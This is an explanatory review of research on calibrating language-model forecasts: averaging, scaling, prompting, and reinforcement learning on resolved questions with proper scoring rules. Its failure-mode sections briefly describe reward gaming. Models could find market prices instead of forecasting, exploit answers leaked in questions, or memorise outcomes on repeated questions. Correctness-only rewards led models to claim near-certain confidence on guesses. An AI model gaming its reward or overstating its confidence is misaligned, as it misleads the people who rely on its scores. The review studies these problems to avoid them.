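A model that answers the same question several times usually gives different probabilities, and averaging them improves the expected score. Suppose two runs give 60% and 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.085, while the average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, the runs' scores average 0.585 and the average forecast scores 0.5625. The gain is 0.0225 either way, which is the square of each run's 15-point distance from the average.

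On the main ForecastBench test in *AIA Forecaster*, a single forecast scored 0.118 and the mean of ten scored 0.114. This gap implies that individual runs typically differed from their average by six or seven percentage points. When a language model picked the best of the ten forecasts, the score was 0.119, worse than the plain average, partly because such models gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model that searched for facts to settle disagreements did better, at 0.1125.

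Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from Llama 3.3 70B, its ECE fell only from 0.119 to 0.099, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.043. If a model learned its overconfidence from web text, averaging ten of its forecasts would mostly preserve it.

Different models may share fewer errors. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of forecasters from ForecastBench, using weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 groups, they found a pair of weaker forecasters that matched or beat the strongest one. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so luck may explain some of these results. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

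*AIA Forecaster* used Platt scaling with a = √3 (about 1.73), a value taken from earlier theoretical work, to move its system's averaged forecasts away from 50%. This turns 90% into 98%, whereas an overconfident model needs its forecasts moved toward 50%. Fitting the correction to an older set of questions instead gave only about half the improvement in the Brier score.

Platt scaling doesn't help every model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system built on GPT-5.1 and found that Platt scaling made the Brier score 1.7% worse, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. They got a larger improvement, 9.3%, by asking related questions, such as whether the event would *not* happen, and training another model to reconcile the answers. Before this step, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22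 percentage points more or less than 100%.

The reconciling model also read the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the improvement shrank to 2.7%. The reasoning seems to contain useful information that GPT-5.1's probabilities didn't fully reflect, although the reconciling model had learned from outcomes how to use it.

### Prompting for calibration

If a model forecasts badly because a question makes it answer like a pundit, asking it to answer like a superforecaster should help. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 such instructions with a plain request for a probability. They used 100 ForecastBench questions and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement:

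| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Imagine similar cases and count how often the event occurs | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 | 17.1 points |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

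Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability and updates it for each piece of evidence, made the forecasts much more extreme and clearly less accurate, perhaps because the models gave each piece of evidence too much weight or counted the same evidence twice. The two prompts about past frequencies gave small improvements that were statistically significant in a simpler analysis but not in the main one.

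The superforecaster prompt made forecasts more extreme but not more accurate, which counts against the idea that these models could forecast much better by imitating a better author. The warning about overconfidence barely changed how extreme the forecasts were, and it had little to correct because they were already close to 50% on average.

A second round added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and longer prompts, including combinations of the best instructions. None of the prompts reliably helped, and one written by superforecasters made the scores worse by 0.023. With only 100 questions, though, the study could have been too small to detect improvements of about 0.01.

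These models are now two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Bosse and colleagues tested a related technique with Gemini 3 Pro, breaking a question into smaller ones. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini used the results in its final forecast. The calibration part of Gemini's Brier score fell from 0.026 to 0.008, so the typical gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies shrank from about 16 percentage points to 9. Gemini got slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so its overall score improved by only about 0.01, which could be due to chance. Schoenegger and colleagues found that merely telling a model to break the question down didn't help, so any benefit for Gemini may have come from the extra research rather than from how the question was asked.

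## Training models on questions that have been resolved

Developers can train a model further on questions with known outcomes and reward it for good probabilities, instead of correcting its forecasts afterward. Every forecast is then scored, which rarely happens with a columnist's predictions. This training has improved calibration in almost every published test, and in some tests the models also got better at picking the more likely outcome.

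### How the training works

The usual method has four steps:

1. **Write questions.** Researchers take resolved questions from prediction markets, or have a language model write new ones from news articles.
2. **Restrict the information.** The model sees only news published before a chosen date, which falls before the outcome. The event must also be more recent than the model's own training text, or the model could simply remember it.
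3. **Sample forecasts.** The model answers each question several times, usually four or eight, and reasons afresh each time.
4. **Score and update.** A program scores each forecast against the outcome, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used language models to write and filter training questions. One model wrote 744,963 questions from 248,321 news articles. A second model rejected invalid questions, chose the best one from each article and rewrote any that gave away the answer. After further filtering, 52,183 questions (7%) remained. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and called the resulting model OpenForecaster.

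For the last step, most studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several of a model's answers to the same question. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes every token in an answer, including its reasoning, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model answers one question four times, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The last column shows the average advantage if 30% of such events happen.

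| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

On a single question, the most extreme forecast in the right direction always scores best. Over many questions about events that happen 30% of the time, the forecasts closest to 30% score best, and forecasts of 20% and 40% tie because each is ten points away.

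### Why honest probabilities earn the most

If an event has probability q and the model states p, its expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The expected reward is the same expression with a minus sign, and its derivative with respect to p is

2(q − p).

This is positive when p is too low, negative when p is too high and zero only at p = q, so training pushes the stated probability p toward the true probability q.

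Training doesn't require anyone to know q, which in practice is the share of events that happen among questions the model can't tell apart. If a model assigns a 90% probability to each event in a group and 75% of them happen, the slope is 2(0.75 − 0.90) = −0.3, and training lowers the forecasts.

The original version of GRPO has an extra step that can undo this. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model answers twice, with 10% and 5%. Without the division, the 5% forecast has an advantage of about +0.004 when the event doesn't happen and −0.046 when it does. Its average advantage is

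0.9 × 0.00375 − 0.1 × 0.04625 = −0.00125,

so training favours the honest 10%. With the division, the advantages become +1 and −1, and the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Training now favours 5%. By the same arithmetic, 2% would then beat 5%, and the forecasts would keep moving toward zero. The division makes a rare, large loss count no more than a common, small gain.

This failure has occurred in practice. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without the division. With it, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. Without it, 7.9% were in those ranges, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, which the researchers reduced by adding penalties.

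*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. It proves that the division can make forecasts too extreme, too flat or skewed toward particular outcomes. In the paper's tests, the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

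Proper scoring rules all reward honest forecasts, but models trained with different rules forecast differently in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel et al.) compares five of these rules by training the same model with each. The log score gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.043, and the Brier score gave the highest AUC, 0.751. A rule that concentrates its penalties near 50% gave the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.095. Under that rule, moving a forecast from 15% to 5% improves the score only a little, so training does less to make low probabilities accurate. The differences between the other rules were small, and the main comparison used one training run per rule.

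### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers usually train reasoning models with a simpler reward: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores stated confidence, so a model loses nothing by sounding certain about a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested an alternative called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

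reward = correct − (p − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and p is the model's stated confidence in its answer. If the answer has a chance q of being right and the model honestly states p = q, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − q) = q².

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

The first term is needed because the model chooses its own answer. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the log score would cause the same problem, even with the first term. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would score zero.

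Damani and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, ECE | Other sets, correct | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

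The correctness-only model seems to have assigned nearly 100% confidence to every answer. A model that always gives 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.37 if it is right 63.0% of the time and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time, and both values match the table. The correctness-only model's AUC of 0.50 also shows that its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The base model was also badly overconfident before any post-training. This is some evidence that pretraining alone can produce inflated confidence, though the model is small and the questions are factual.

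On HotpotQA, a separate classifier achieved much of RLCR's benefit without changing how the model answers. It was trained to predict which of the correctness-only model's answers were right, and had an ECE of 0.07. On the other datasets, the classifier's ECE was 0.24, close to RLCR's 0.21, but RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUC 0.68 against 0.58).

### OpenForecaster's reward

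OpenForecaster answers a question about who will become Ukraine's prime minister, for example, with a name and a probability. Its developers began with a Brier score over every possible answer and assumed that the model gives 0% to all the names it doesn't mention. The reward is then

- −(1 − p)² if the answer is right
- −1 − p² if the answer is wrong.

The extra −1 is the penalty for giving the actual prime minister 0%. For an honest model, with p = q, the expected reward is

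−q(1 − q)² − (1 − q)(1 + q²) = q² − 1.

This increases with q, so the reward also favours the more likely answer. The reward equals RLCR's reward minus 1, and subtracting a constant does not affect training.

On hard questions, though, this reward gives a model little incentive to guess. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns on average only 0.01 more than writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A model trained this way wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The developers then added a further point for each correct answer, which raised the average benefit of the 10% guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The added point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so reporting that probability honestly still earns the highest reward on average.

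### Results on yes-or-no questions

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a log-score reward on questions that a program wrote from news. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) let a model search the web during training so it could also learn what to look for. The table compares these two studies with the two earlier ones by Turtel's group. Arrows show the change from the untrained model to the trained one.

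| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 500 written from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Brier reward | 7,076 | 965 written from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
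| *Do Your Own Research* | 2,113 | 265 from Polymarket | 0.254 after training | 0.185 → 0.128 |

The studies can't be ranked by their scores, because their questions differ in difficulty. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, avoids such rankings partly because an audit found that papers often leave out details of their systems.

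In the first study, the trained model beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202, but not the market price, which scored 0.151. The trained model's result combines seven forecasts per question, so some of the gain may come from averaging.

The Metaculus result is the most useful check on whether the training generalizes, since people with no connection to the training program wrote those questions. But the untrained model scored barely better than it would have by answering 50% every time. If about 30% of these questions resolved Yes, as is usual on Metaculus, always answering 30% would score 0.21. Learning this base rate could account for about half of the improvement.

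*Do Your Own Research* presents its model as ahead of every frontier model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. Its lead over Opus 4.5 was 0.002, which is too small on 265 questions to show that either model is better. Both models did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50% (0.25) and much worse than the market (0.189). The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%.

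The drop in calibration error, from 0.185 to 0.128, is more convincing. The error fell by a similar proportion in a version without search, from 0.170 to 0.103, so better research can't fully explain the drop. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model answered only 79% of the questions, while the trained model answered nearly all of them. A refusal earned a reward of 0.55 and a forecast of 50% always earned 0.75, so training clearly favored answering over refusing.

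In one of the study's printed examples, the model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. Its estimate started at 15%, fell to 8% after it read old articles about sanctions, and jumped to 75% after it found a report that a nuclear deal was under negotiation. It submitted 20% after identifying that mediators were handling the talks and that the question required Trump to attend in person. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 35%. No such meeting took place. The jump to 75% shows how strongly one article can change even a trained model's forecast, though this is a single, selected case.

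### Other trained forecasters

OpenForecaster's developers use a score on which higher is better and any answer given with 0% confidence gets zero. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-8B initially scored −0.009, slightly worse than if it had given every answer 0% confidence. Training on 20,000 free-form questions raised its score to 0.086 and its accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. On 302 later questions from different news outlets, the final model got 33% right and scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

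Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. The scale is a log score on which always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. After training, the model typically assigned the actual outcome a probability of about 69%, up from 65%. Always answering 18.8%, the rate of Yes outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training added 7 points when the model had Mantic's forecasting tools and research gathered in advance, but only 3 without them.

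*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions that often had more than two options. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. Ye and colleagues also had models forecast from evidence that other models had gathered, and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the probabilities that the model drew from it.

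Most of these projects use events that have already happened, but *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on future events. Each evening the models forecast about 500 events due the next day, and the system rewarded them once it had looked up the outcomes. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days of training. But the system didn't block prediction-market websites, so the models could have raised their rewards by learning to find market prices.

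Several of the groups have a commercial interest in good results. Lightning Rod Labs employs everyone who wrote *Future-as-Label*, and its data platform generated the paper's training questions. Its staff also led the other two studies by Turtel's group. Mantic's post appears on the website of Thinking Machines, which provides the training service that Mantic used. Lightning Rod Labs has released the model and data for *Future-as-Label*. University researchers and research institutes, who produced OpenForecaster and *FutureWorld*, also found improvements, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the companies.

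### How the training can fail

The most obvious risk is that a model learns only how often questions resolve Yes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 27.0% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened, and training shifted the forecasts toward low probabilities. The model learned more than the average rate, since its Brier score was 0.165 and always answering 28.5% would score 0.204, which is worse. But its AUC rose only from 0.725 to 0.751, so much of the gain probably came from better calibration to this kind of question. A harder test would use questions that mostly resolve Yes, where training would make the forecasts worse if the model had mainly learned to answer low.

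Leaked answers can harm training as well as testing. More than 40% of the questions selected for OpenForecaster contained the answer in their text, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, presumably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training improved the model once the developers removed the leaks. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

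Late reporting causes a subtler leak. OpenForecaster's prompts include articles published at least a month before a question's resolution date, but newspapers sometimes report an event weeks after it happened. When the developers checked candidate test questions, about 30% had a listed date more than a month from the earliest one they could find. They corrected the test dates but left the training dates unchanged because of the cost. Some training prompts may therefore have contained the answer, which would teach a model to trust articles too much.

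Questions written from finished news stories also favour events that happened. A model asked "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" can infer that someone will be confirmed. Training on thousands of such questions gives a model practice at choosing between names, but not at judging whether the government will change at all. Tetlock's experts did worst on questions about whether change would happen, because they expected too much of it. OpenForecaster's developers acknowledge that relying on news skews their questions.

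*Future-as-Label* avoids most of this problem by writing each question from articles published before the outcome, so the question writer doesn't know what will happen. But it discards questions that another model can't resolve confidently. If events that don't happen get less news coverage, this removes more No answers than Yes answers. *FutureWorld* discarded about 36% of its questions because no outcome was available by the next evening, and some of those events had been postponed or cancelled.

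Repeating questions during training is also risky. Turtel's group showed its 14-billion-parameter model each question only once, because on a second pass the model could remember the outcome and do best by answering 0 or 100%. OpenForecaster still improved on later events after five passes through its questions. This may be because its answers are names, which are harder to memorize than a Yes or No.

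The position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two deeper limits. First, a single outcome is a noisy guide to an event's probability, and rare events such as American presidential elections have few similar cases to average over. The paper suggests training on market prices as well as outcomes for such events, although a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market. Second, the questions must come from the short period after the model's training text ends. If that period is a boom, a model trained on its economic questions may learn that growth continues, which would be wrong in a recession.

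### Long-range, conditional and free-form forecasts

Nearly all the training questions resolve within about three months, and those in *FutureWorld* resolve the next day. Nobody can yet score the trained models on events ten years away, where Tetlock's experts were most overconfident.

OpenForecaster's developers tested it indirectly, by checking whether its forecasts about events up to 2028 contradict one another. After training, a measure based on the profit a trader could make from the contradictions fell by 15%, and a second, statistical measure fell by 4%. (The main text of the paper gives 44% and 19%, but its detailed results don't support those figures.) Results on the checks of conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if tariffs rise, improved by 2% to 15% or stayed about the same. Results on the checks of an event and its opposite got worse, by 46% on one measure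 and 37% on the other.

Even a large improvement in consistency would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who gives 50% to every event and its opposite is perfectly consistent without knowing which is more likely. The worse results for opposites matter more, because they could mean that the training has added a bias toward Yes or No.

Gains also depend on the format of the questions. When the developers trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, its score on free-form questions rose only from −0.009 to 0.004. Training on free-form questions alone didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts. The model seems to learn habits that suit the format it trains on, which is why the developers used both. *FutureWorld* found better transfer, with models trained on yes-or-no questions improving on a mixture of multiple-choice and numerical ones.

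Calibration carries over between subjects more easily when the format stays the same. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on science and general-knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting, and RLCR's model became better calibrated on new question sets.

None of this training covers forecasts in ordinary prose, so a trained model could still be vague in conversation. OpenForecaster's training excludes longer forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

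### What success shows about the cause

Training on outcomes lowers forecasts that are too high, whatever the cause. The slope 2(q − p) depends only on the stated probability, q, and how often the events happen, p. If a model gives 90% when it should give 75%, the correction is the same whether the 90% came from columnists in the pretraining text, from human raters who preferred confident answers or from the wording of the prompt. So if this training corrects overly high forecasts, that doesn't show that they came from pretraining.

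The cause is even harder to identify because nearly all the forecasting studies started with models that had already been through post-training. To separate the two causes, researchers could give the base and chat versions of one model the same training on outcomes. If the base version started out well calibrated and the chat version needed a large correction, post-training would be the more likely cause. If both needed the same correction, the problem would probably predate post-training.

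The small amount of data suggests that the training corrects general habits rather than particular false beliefs. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses 7,076 yes-or-no outcomes, which contain less than 6,000 bits of information, or about 750 bytes, the size of a short paragraph. That is enough to teach a model to lower its probabilities or to give less weight to dramatic articles, but far too little to replace thousands of false beliefs about particular countries, companies and people. If web text has given models such beliefs, most of them probably survive this training, and better calibration would only lower the models' confidence in them.
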